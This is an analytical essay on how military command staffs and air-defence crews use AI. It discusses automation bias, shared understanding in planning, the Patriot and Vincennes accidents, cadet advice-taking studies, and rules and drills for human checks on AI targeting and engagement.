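If nobody penalises switching, λ is zero and the worker picks the answer more likely to be right. Raters who count three switches as one wrong answer set λ at about 0.33. Suppose a worker thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right and their own answer 35%. The threshold for keeping their own answer is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27, and 0.35 is above it, so the worker keeps the worse answer. The actual workers lost less accuracy than this example might suggest, probably because few were this torn between the two answers or expected such a harsh penalty.

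Almog also found that workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. They could choose one trait for the public feedback on their profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When they expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled.

These workers didn't know the specialist, and nobody asked them to explain an answer. A captain who can give reasons may feel less pressure to look independent. Still, the experiment suggests that if leaders count how often officers rewrite or reject AI drafts, officers may make needless changes to show that they have thought about the drafts, and some of those changes will be errors. It is safer for leaders to ask officers what they checked.

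### Questions that apply to everyone

The commander could begin every briefing with the same questions, whether or not anyone used AI:

- Where do the main facts and figures come from?
- What did you check, and how?
- What has nobody checked?
- Who answers for this?

When a commander questions everyone, people who admit using AI are not singled out, and a captain has less reason to take a routine question personally. The commander can still check some reports more closely than others, since an AI-drafted march table may need more checking than one from a planner with a good record. But the commander should justify any difference by pointing to errors the unit has found. Otherwise people may think they are being checked more closely because they admitted using AI.

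The presenter can answer most of this in a few sentences: "The tool drafted this from the division's order. I compared every unit name with the order and recalculated the first two legs. Nobody has checked the fuel figures." The commander now knows what still needs checking, and the captain has mentioned the AI as an ordinary fact about how the work was done. Saying this may not protect the captain's standing, because trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people said that a human had reviewed the output. A specific list of checks might reassure people more than that general statement, but nobody seems to have compared the two. The list still helps the commander make the decision.

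It works only if the commander responds to an admitted gap as calmly as to a mistaken objection, asks whether the gap matters, and either accepts the risk or gives someone time to close it.

One named person should answer for each report, even if several people worked on it. That person must be able to say who wrote and checked each line, correct errors, and hold the report back if it isn't ready, but doesn't have to do all the writing and checking. They need time to check and the authority to delay the report; otherwise, naming them only decides in advance whom to blame. Earlier experiments on accountability had mixed results, so the main reason to name someone is practical: everyone knows whom to ask and who must act on the answer.

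Staff should be able to ask the same questions about the commander's own orders. If they ask where a recommendation came from, the commander could say, "The AI suggested it. I chose it because it keeps the reserve close to the bridge, and I haven't checked the timings myself." This kind of explanation raised trust in Gordon's experiments. It also shows junior officers that they can admit in front of everyone that they used AI or haven't checked a figure.

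## Using AI in a command staff without losing shared understanding

Suppose a battalion commander knows that the reserve is staying near a bridge to protect the fuel trucks. If the enemy destroys the bridge, that commander can still act sensibly, while one who knows only the reserve's location has to call for instructions. Mission command relies on commanders knowing the reasons behind a plan. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command, lists shared understanding as one of seven principles of mission command, alongside mutual trust and the commander's intent.

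Staffs build much of their shared understanding while they plan, so a tool that produces the plan faster could leave them with less shared understanding. The evidence comes from essays and from staff officers and instructors who described exercises they took part in or watched. No study here compared similar staffs with and without AI, or varied how a commander questioned the AI's output.

### From an order to a plan

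The US Army's main planning method is the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a summary from the commercial handbook publisher The Lightning Press, lists the method's seven steps. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. The last column shows where the brigade at Fort Polk, whose AI-drafted order opened the first section, used AI.

| Step | What people learn by discussing it | AI at Fort Polk |
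|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | What the division wants, and by when | Listed tasks, limits and deadlines |
| 2. Mission analysis | What the problem is, and what nobody knows yet | Drafted the analysis |
| 3. Course of action development | Which options exist | None; officers worked at the map |
| 4. Course of action analysis (war-gaming) | Where each option could fail | Suggested awkward questions, though for a separate meeting |
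| 5. Course of action comparison | What each option gives up | None reported |
| 6. Course of action approval | Which risks the commander accepts, and why | None; the commander decided |
| 7. Orders production | What the other units will be doing | Drafted the order, timelines and matrices |

Someone who reads only the finished order misses most of the reasoning behind it, because orders seldom list every option the staff rejected and why. If the staff rejected the southern route because it floods, a battalion that finds the northern route blocked needs to know that, and the people who argued about the routes will remember it.

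Some tools go further than Fort Polk's. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental planning system. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) cites work by Goecks and Waytowich in which COA-GPT generated courses of action faster and matched the commander's intent more closely. But a staff could receive such a plan and still be unable to explain why it is better than the alternatives.

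### What the brigade's officers reported

In their Modern War Institute article, the three Fort Polk captains describe five jobs in which AI helped most. The first was reading the division's order. A tool extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the staff validated them. Within an hour, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order so they could start preparing. A second tool then drafted the mission analysis, but people still had to validate the essential tasks, judge the assumptions and assess the risks.

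The third job, which the captains considered the most important, was turning the plans officer's spoken explanation into an order. The fourth was keeping timelines, task lists and matrices consistent each time the plan changed. Finally, the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate hard questions and took them to a meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

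The brigade did not use AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The plans officer, commander and operations officer developed the courses of action themselves.

The staff produced three brigade orders in about 23 hours each. Army practice reserves two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units, so a brigade that plans for 23 hours needs at least 69 hours between receiving its order and starting the operation. The captains say this pace is much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises, and that it gave the commander and staff more time to think.

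That is plausible, but the article has no comparison brigade and no record of how people spent the time they saved. No one tested whether the battalions understood these orders better than orders written without AI. The captains were assessing their own staff's work, and one of them was the staff's innovation officer. They also acknowledge that the tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that the enemy was not attacking, and they advise staffs to rehearse planning without AI.

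The order-drafting tool had nothing to draft until officers had worked out the plan and explained it aloud. This is a good reason to have people talk through a plan before AI writes it up.

### When the AI's plan came first

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College team that asked AI for a plan early in a July 2025 wargame about the Pacific. The team used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Instructors had discouraged using AI at the start, but the players asked it for solutions as soon as they were allowed to.

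Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, keeping their later thinking close to the first answer, and nearly made them lose the game.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists on a basic course proposed US responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. But neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned either. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because earlier classes had also begun to leave Taiwan out once it was in the news less.

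Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal but still argue from the Taiwan case that generative AI is by design incapable of abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation from incomplete facts). One exercise with a 2024 model cannot show that, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe anyone asking the model what the proposals had left out. The case is better read as another example of people and an AI missing the same thing because they worked from the same material.

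The anchoring explanation is more useful to a commander. It fits the INSEAD experiments, in which teams that got an algorithm's advice early put less effort into working out the problem together. The contrast with Fort Polk also suggests that it matters whether the staff or the AI produces the first plan. But the two groups had different tasks, tools and levels of experience, any of which could explain why one did better.

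### Where the saved time goes

The captains argue that AI gives staffs more time for judgement, but whether staffs use the time that way depends on the commander. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) report that a British brigade made parts of its planning ten times faster in an operational deployment. They also warn that a faster tempo could turn planning into a continuous 24-hour cycle and give front-line units more information to process. The staff would then use the saved hours to produce more plans.

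In the Microsoft trial, workers with an AI assistant spent less time on email but no more time in meetings. Commanders therefore can't assume that staff will talk more when they email less. A commander who wants the staff to spend an hour talking at the map will need to schedule it.

If AI cuts a brigade's planning from 23 hours to 17, the commander can spend the six hours saved on discussion or send the order to the battalions six hours earlier. Sending it early gives the battalions more time for their own discussions, which also build shared understanding. It is probably the better choice when the plan is simple and the battalions have a lot to prepare.

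### Whether senior commanders will take decisions back

People have worried for decades that digital systems would undermine mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a 1990s prediction that "Mission Command will have died with the last non-digital company command." The US Army still had mission command in its doctrine in 2019, but doctrine is weak evidence of what commanders do. According to War on the Rocks, the renewed interest in mission command after 2012 was partly a reaction to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up with events.

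*Mission Command*, a reading list from the US Army Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), summarises officers' student papers on the risks and benefits of sharing information across a command. Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that when every level of command has the same live data, senior commanders may bypass their subordinates to act faster. Major Salvatore Corrado adds that leaders feel compelled to step in when they see a subordinate depart slightly from what they expected, and that this erodes trust. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald, by contrast, argues that a shared picture lets subordinates act independently because they can see what everyone else is doing.

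The same screen can have both effects. Balis and O'Neill expect AI to give headquarters more knowledge of the front and junior commanders more knowledge of the overall situation, but also to make senior commanders more tempted to take control. These are arguments, and none of these authors measured how often commanders intervened before and after getting such a system.

Limited time has helped keep commanders from making their subordinates' decisions for them. Suppose three battalions each face ten decisions an hour, and the brigade commander needs three minutes for each decision. Making all 30 would take 90 minutes every hour, more time than the commander has. If AI summaries cut the time to one minute per decision, all 30 would take only 30 minutes. AI could therefore make micromanagement practical for the first time, even though the summaries may omit what a battalion commander knows about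 exhausted troops or a muddy road.

The US Army manual recommends tighter central control when units must synchronise closely, as in a river crossing, and more freedom in a pursuit. It also quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought the advantage of constant personal intervention "largely illusory". A commander can apply both points by announcing before the operation which decisions will stay at brigade. If the screen shows something odd, the commander can ask the battalion, "What are you seeing?" before changing its orders.

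Decisions could become centralised even if no senior commander interferes. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that commanders at every level will rely on the same imperfect model. Three battalion commanders might then make the same mistake while each believes the decision was their own.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* favours giving each level different information. In its example, a front-line leader gets only the information he needs to request a strike, while headquarters analyses the rest. This would spare junior leaders from having to sort through too much data, but it would also let the software determine what information they don't see. Staffs could reduce that risk by letting units see what the system filtered out and by telling them in person about anything that affects the purpose of the operation.

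### Fit between people, tools and task

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) focuses on how well people, tools and data work together in a particular environment. Pfaff's contrast between identifying a tank and drafting a course of action matches what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call puzzles and mysteries. A reliability score helps with puzzles, which have a right answer, but is little help with mysteries, which may have no right answer that anyone can confirm in time.

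Pfaff proposes judging three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit is whether the system shows relevant information accurately and clearly, including what it is unsure about.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that agree with the evidence and can guide action.
- Adaptive fit is whether feedback leads them to change their view and make better decisions over time.

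The Pacific wargame shows why this can be more useful than an accuracy score. The plan left out the resource limits, the players inferred that it would work, and they took thirty minutes to notice the omission. A better model might have prevented the first failure, but a rule that the logistics officer checks every plan for resources could have caught it even with the same model.

Pfaff suggests assessing inference by listing rival explanations and scoring how much of the evidence each one explains, ignores or contradicts. For example, widely spaced enemy vehicles might be hiding from sensors, protecting air defences or driving badly. The staff would score the explanations again as reports arrive and watch for trends. They would not need to fully understand how the model works, since officers already use many instruments they could not explain. They trust these because someone has calibrated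 them and colleagues check the results.

One measure Pfaff adopts, "cognitive resonance", could do harm. It rates from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match a decision-maker's preferences and expectations, so a tool that always agreed with the commander would score 1. The measure conflicts with Pfaff's warning that judging AI by experience can reinforce bias. Staffs should therefore keep agreement separate from the evidence scores. Pfaff has not tested whether teams with better fit make better decisions.

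He is more convincing when he warns, as Stein did, that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. Whether this makes a more reliable tool more dangerous depends on how much less carefully they check it. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and the staff catch 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are unnoticed errors. If a new version is wrong 4% of the time but the staff catch only 40% of its errors, unnoticed errors rise to 2.4% of outputs. If the new version is wrong only 1% of the time, the staff are better off even if they catch nothing, unless the remaining errors are much more serious.

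A staff also has to judge an AI agent's suitability task by task. Nichols, who wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates with a record of qualifications, cites test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but failed twice at one that takes them ten seconds. A staff that had seen only the first result would have expected far too much of the model on the second task.

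### Whether five kinds of trust multiply

Balis and O’Neill divide trust in military AI into five "trust points":

- Deployment trust concerns the purpose for which people use the AI.
- Data trust concerns what goes into it.
- Process trust concerns how it handles the data.
- Output trust concerns what comes out.
- Organisational trust concerns whether the headquarters around it can use it well.

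They call these points multiplicative, so that zero trust in one makes overall trust zero.

Taken literally, the multiplication gives odd results. If trust is 0.8 on all five, the product is only 0.33. Splitting data trust into separate scores for friendly and enemy data, each also 0.8, lowers it to 0.26 although nobody's opinion has changed. Balis and O'Neill offer no scale or data, so they probably meant the multiplication as a metaphor for how low trust in any one of the five weakens the whole.

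Even as a metaphor, it does not fit Fort Polk well. The section chiefs refused to treat any AI output as validated, which looks like zero output trust, yet the brigade used AI for all three orders. The claim could still hold if thinking the drafts worth checking counts as trust, but then almost any use of a tool would count.

A staff section can use an AI draft without trusting it if someone checks the whole draft. Suppose the section needs 90 minutes to write its part of an order by hand. If AI drafts it in 5 minutes and a full check takes 30, the section saves 55 minutes. The draft still saves time as long as checking and correcting it take less than 85 minutes.

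In an example from the Balis and O'Neill paper, French parachute regiments lost confidence when machines began packing their parachutes. The army restored it by making each machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. This gave the soldiers evidence about the machine's output, from someone with a strong reason to get it right, without requiring them to learn how the machine worked. A commander's spot checks on AI drafts can work the same way if the commander picks the paragraphs at random.

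In some cases, a single zero does prevent use. If a commander bans AI for courses of action, as Colonel Bell did, the staff won't use it for them even if the data is good. A crew that distrusts the data and has no time to check an output has reason enough to ignore it. The multiplication is therefore most accurate when people must accept an output unchecked, and least accurate in deliberate planning.

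### A four-hour planning cycle

The following cycle is an untested illustration, and all its times are invented. A brigade receives an order at 06:00 to cross a river at 18:00. Under the one-third rule, it has until 10:00 to give its three battalions their orders. The last column shows how many minutes each exchange adds.

| Start | Step and AI product | Commander's question | Who answers | Minutes |
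|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Receipt: AI lists the tasks | "Which of these did the division not state outright?" | Operations officer, with the order open | 4 |
| 06:40 | Mission analysis: AI lists the risks | "What did you write down that isn't here?" | Section heads, most junior first | 10 |
| 07:20 | Commander's intent: no AI | "What are we trying to achieve, in your own words?" | Engineer and fire support officer | 4 |
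| 07:30 | Courses of action: no AI | Open discussion at the map | Everyone present | 0 |
| 08:15 | War-gaming: AI suggests questions | "Which of these could break the plan?" | Executive officer | 5 |
| 08:50 | Comparison and approval: AI calculates march times | "Where does the three-hour figure come from?" | Plans officer, after recalculating the longest leg | 8 |
| 09:10 | Order: AI drafts it from a recording | "What has nobody checked?" | Validators, after 15 minutes' reading | 18 |
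| 09:45 | Briefing: no AI | "What will you do if the bridge is down?" | The three battalion commanders | 6 |

At 06:40, the section heads spend five minutes writing down their main risks before they open the AI's list. The engineer writes that the bridge may not hold the fuel trucks. The AI missed this because the division's order gave no weight limit. The exercise would not catch a risk that nobody thinks of, as happened with Taiwan, so the commander might also invite an officer from a neighbouring unit.

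At 08:50, the plans officer finds that the march will take four hours instead of three. The commander asks whether this changes which route is better. It doesn't, but the battalions will have to leave an hour earlier.

The final exchange tests whether the battalions can act on their own. One battalion commander says, "If the bridge is down, I'll take everyone over the ford." The brigade commander replies, "The artillery needs the ford until ten tonight. After that, use it without asking me." The order contained both facts, but the battalion commander had not connected them. He now understands the conflict and knows that he can decide for himself to use the ford after ten.

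The exchanges take 55 minutes, or 23% of the four hours. They take more work than that suggests, since six validators reading for 15 minutes each use 90 person-minutes. About 10 of the 55 minutes, for the intent and the battalions' answers, would be worthwhile even without AI. If AI saves 95 minutes of listing and drafting, the brigade gains 50 minutes after subtracting the other 45 minutes of questions. That is slightly more than the 45 minutes it spends at the map, which a staff short of time might otherwise have cut.

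With only two hours to plan, the commander could keep the validators' reading, the march-time check and the battalion commanders' answers, which together take 29 minutes. The brigade would then be more exposed to risks that the AI left out, because nobody would have made their own list of risks.

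## Writing rules and training that encourage justified doubt

A staff planning a river crossing has hours to question an AI's output, but an air-defence crew may have less than a minute, so it depends heavily on rules and drills that other people set long before. Those people have to decide what the weapon does if nobody intervenes, who may stop it, and what happens to a crew member who stops it by mistake.

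The evidence on rules that encourage justified doubt comes from accidents in which commanders and crews made the decisions, and from studies of officers and cadets who answered alone. None of it compares crews whose leaders questioned the software with crews whose leaders did not.

### Two services with similar weapons

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army uses Patriot and how the US Navy uses AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and they give crews much the same options.

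| Division of work | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| People identify the contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies the contact | Automatic identification mode | Identification rules that the crew can switch on |
| Software picks out threats, people fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| Software fires unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

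Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics found that crew training had too many rote drills and too little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, according to an assessment that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews had become biased towards reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

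Three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot followed in Iraq that year. Two began with the misclassification of coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so it is not evidence of how far Patriot crews trusted their software.

Changing the default would not have been enough, because in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified contact. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system run by inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automated.

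The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying contacts. On AEGIS, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that the equipment that reads aircraft identification signals might be faulty. If a contact gave no signal, crews were to send as many friendly aircraft as possible to it.

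Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards human decisions, but the manual is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the manual, crews were also supposed to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct signal came back, and to train until actions became "almost second nature", which could describe a rote drill. The Navy issued the manual three years after its worst AEGIS accident, so it can't show how the crew in that accident had trained.

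### What the comparison can and cannot show

Some of these differences plausibly mattered. When software fires by default, a misclassified aircraft is lost unless somebody notices the mistake within seconds. Someone is more likely to notice if several people help to identify the aircraft, provided they look at the evidence separately. Training in judgement gives an operator grounds for doubting what the screen shows. In the semi-automatic incidents, a person had to decide whether to fire and still followed the system, which suggests that training mattered at least as much as the operating mode.

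Comparing two services cannot prove any of this. The Army and Navy differed in training, staffing, rules, threats and surroundings, so nobody can tell which difference explains their accident records. The comparison also omits how many contacts each service handled safely. If Patriot batteries tracked ten times as many friendly aircraft as AEGIS ships did, they could have had more accidents while making fewer errors per aircraft. Counting deaths instead of accidents would favour the Army, because the Navy's single accident killed 290 people.

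### What the Vincennes crew had on their screens

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran also used for fighters. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its warnings, and the captain gave the order to fire.

According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. This would make the accident a case of people rejecting a correct machine. The official record supports the claim that AEGIS showed the aircraft climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

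Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the evidence in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that AEGIS was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a job that people had to do.

| | What the equipment provided | What the crew reported |
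|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Accurate readings of a climbing aircraft | A descending aircraft |
| Identity | A signal of the kind civilian aircraft send, and at least one military signal | An F-14 fighter |

The military signal was probably real but came from another aircraft. The operator had set the equipment to listen around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. The civilian signal did not prove that the contact was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft could send it too. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

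The altitude error is harder to explain. Three colleagues agreed with the officer who reported the descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently, so all four may have repeated one mistake.

The false reports spread beyond the ship. In his first public account, Crowe said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

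A rule requiring the crew to doubt only the software would not have caught the altitude error, because the software's figure was correct. Rules must therefore require checks on human reports too. In his review, Crowe accepted that nobody can double-check everything in battle, but he wanted a senior watch officer to confirm important reports, especially those that change the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fires.

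Such a check could have been quick. The airliner was closing at five to six miles a minute, and 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Reading the altitude twice, five seconds apart, would have let the aircraft come about half a mile closer. A superior could ask "Altitude now?" twice. This is more useful than "Are you sure?" because it makes the operator look at the data again. Crowe also suggested that the large display could show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

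A correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. The captain testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. Even without the F-14 report, the contact would have kept its original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was arguing that the captain had acted reasonably, so others might give the errors more weight. But he pointed to the assumption a crew must make about a contact it cannot identify, and rule-writers can change that.

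### Do cadets follow bad advice less often?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how future officers respond to advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged from the shapes of wings and tails whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds, and the pictures hid some features. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random.

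The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people came from nine countries, had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice round | 77% | 52% |
| Switched answers after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

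The switching rates come from the paper's descriptive tables. Its discussion section gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, apparently calculated differently. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly three-fifths as often as the public.

The two bottom rows cover only AI advice on the easier pictures, where people could have checked the answer themselves. Automation bias here means switching to follow wrong advice. The percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

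Cadets also switched almost twice as often when an adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about equally often either way (11.7% against 11.4%). The cadets' response is sensible when such descriptions are true, although in the experiment advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right.

The figures for algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. The researchers counted any failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection of it. Five easier pictures for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice on four-ninths of them, would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 the paper reports. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer was counted as averse to algorithms. Cadets would then not have rejected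 44% of the good advice they were given, and the similar rates could hide a real difference between the groups.

The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but the experiment cannot show that training caused it. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI tools were more common. They all attended one selective American institution, 72% were men compared with 43% of the public, and they knew more about AI. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The public also scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

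Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, and the gap remained. But no adjustment can separate training from the other things that all the cadets shared and the public did not, such as having passed West Point's selection. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove that training had an effect. A fairer test would randomly give half of a class the AI training a term early and test everyone before the other half took it. It could also put cadets in crews with a commander, since the cadets in this study answered alone.

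### What makes officers trust AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) measured officers' attitudes instead of their decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in features such as precision, human control, casualties and regulation. Officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

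Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower for the most deaths than for the fewest. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether US adversaries had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

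In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and cautions that the officers do not represent the US military. Before giving their rating, the officers also learned how many civilians would die, which no commander can know. The paper draws conclusions about strategic decisions, but its scenario concerned a technology that Army forces use in a war.

A rule that raises trust is not necessarily a good rule. Precision and human control affect whether a system will do harm. Regulation affects this only if it forces someone to test the system or limit its use. Otherwise, it could reassure officers without making the AI any more reliable. Rule-writers could require developers to give crews error rates for each task, so that crews can base their trust on how well the system performs.

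Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. That is a reason to set a minimum accuracy in the rules instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty. The finding seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, though the two groups answered very different questions.

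### Choosing the default

Automatic fire makes most sense when an attack leaves no time for a decision and no friendly aircraft are nearby. Where airliners or friendly aircraft may be present, the default should normally require a person to fire.

A rule that permits automatic fire at missiles but not at aircraft relies on the software to distinguish between them. If the software classifies an aircraft as a missile, the rule allows automatic fire at an aircraft it was meant to protect. A commander should choose the mode using information from outside the system, such as flight schedules and the positions of friendly units, and return to the safer mode when the particular threat has passed.

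The rules also need a default for contacts that nobody can identify. Keeping "unidentified" separate from "assumed hostile" on the display would remind a captain that the evidence is missing, because the first term describes what the crew knows and the second how they should act. The rule can still permit fire at an unidentified contact that comes too close, but it should specify the distance and the checks required first.

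### Who may stop an action, and for how long

The power to pause an engagement can be wider than the power to start one. Suppose firing on a friendly aircraft causes a loss of 100, and a ten-second pause causes a loss of 5 if the contact is hostile. If the pause would reveal whether the contact is friendly, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a friendly contact exceeds 5/105, or about 5%. But if letting a hostile contact through also causes a loss of 100, the crew should refuse to fire at all only when the contact is more likely to be friendly than hostile.

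These invented numbers support a rule under which any qualified crew member can call a short pause, and only the commander or a named deputy can extend or end it. The person who calls it should give a reason that others can check, such as "the altitude is rising". When a missile is fifteen seconds away, a ten-second pause could do as much harm as not firing, so the commander has to decide in advance whether pauses are allowed.

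Approval also takes time, and this became a public dispute in 2026. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The semi-automatic Patriot engagements support their concern. AI can also reduce the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an account in which a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were support staff who may never have examined a target, but twenty people still have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

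If software proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has one minute for each. If it takes six minutes to trace a target to its sources and look for signs of civilians, the officer can properly check only ten an hour. The unit can find five more officers, slow down, or admit that 50 targets an hour go ahead without a proper check, but a rule that only requires "human approval" lets it avoid this choice.

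The case for speed is strongest when defending against an attack. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that experts warned the military must work out how to counter fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may not have the same oversight. A crew under attack by such agents can't spend six minutes on each one, but staff deciding whether to target a building that will still be there tomorrow usually have that time, so the time limit should depend on how much harm a delay would cause. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Two figures worth requesting are how many minutes approvers have for each target and what share of targets they reject.

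### Protecting people who stop an action by mistake

If crews pause whenever the chance of a friendly contact exceeds 5%, up to 19 in 20 pauses may prove unnecessary. Punishing crews for these would also discourage useful pauses, so they need to know in advance what will happen to someone who pauses unnecessarily.

After the Vincennes accident, the Pentagon protected those who had fired. Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the mistakes did not come from negligence and no one would be disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for AEGIS operators. Rules revised after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 had stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Such rules give someone who wrongly fires a defence that someone who wrongly holds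 fire may not have.

AI advice could widen this gap. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that commanders who trust their own judgement and get it wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. He offers no data on how military investigators treat the two cases, but commanders who expect this difference have an incentive to follow the AI.

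Rule-writers could state that nobody will be disciplined for calling a pause just because the contact turned out to be hostile. This would protect people who gave an honest reason at the time and followed the commander's decision after the check, but not anyone who ignored the evidence or kept pausing without a reason. Since a commander can quietly punish a subordinate through a poor evaluation, someone outside the unit should review a sample of pauses and what later happened to the people who called them.

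### Drills with planted errors

Hay wants soldiers to practise with AI that is wrong, degraded or manipulated, much as they practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails. He also wants leaders to question AI in front of subordinates, and the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where people are tired and under pressure. He does not report a trial of this training.

Training drills should include the whole crew and its usual leader. Hay cites NASA experiments in which crews whose electronic checklists gave wrong automated cues followed those cues more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with paper checklists. A drill for one operator at a time would not show this reduced discussion.

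Trainers should plant errors in human reports as well as in the software. In one run, the software might label an airliner as a fighter. In another, the software might be right, but an operator has been told beforehand to report that a climbing aircraft is descending. The crew passes if someone checks the altitude before the commander fires, whoever made the mistake.

Most outputs in a drill have to be sound, or crews will learn to reject everything. Suppose a drill has 100 contacts and trainers plant errors in ten. One crew stops eight of the errors and five of the 90 sound engagements. Another stops nine errors and 45 sound engagements. The second crew catches one more error, but it would be dangerous to rely on in an attack because it stops half of the sound engagements.

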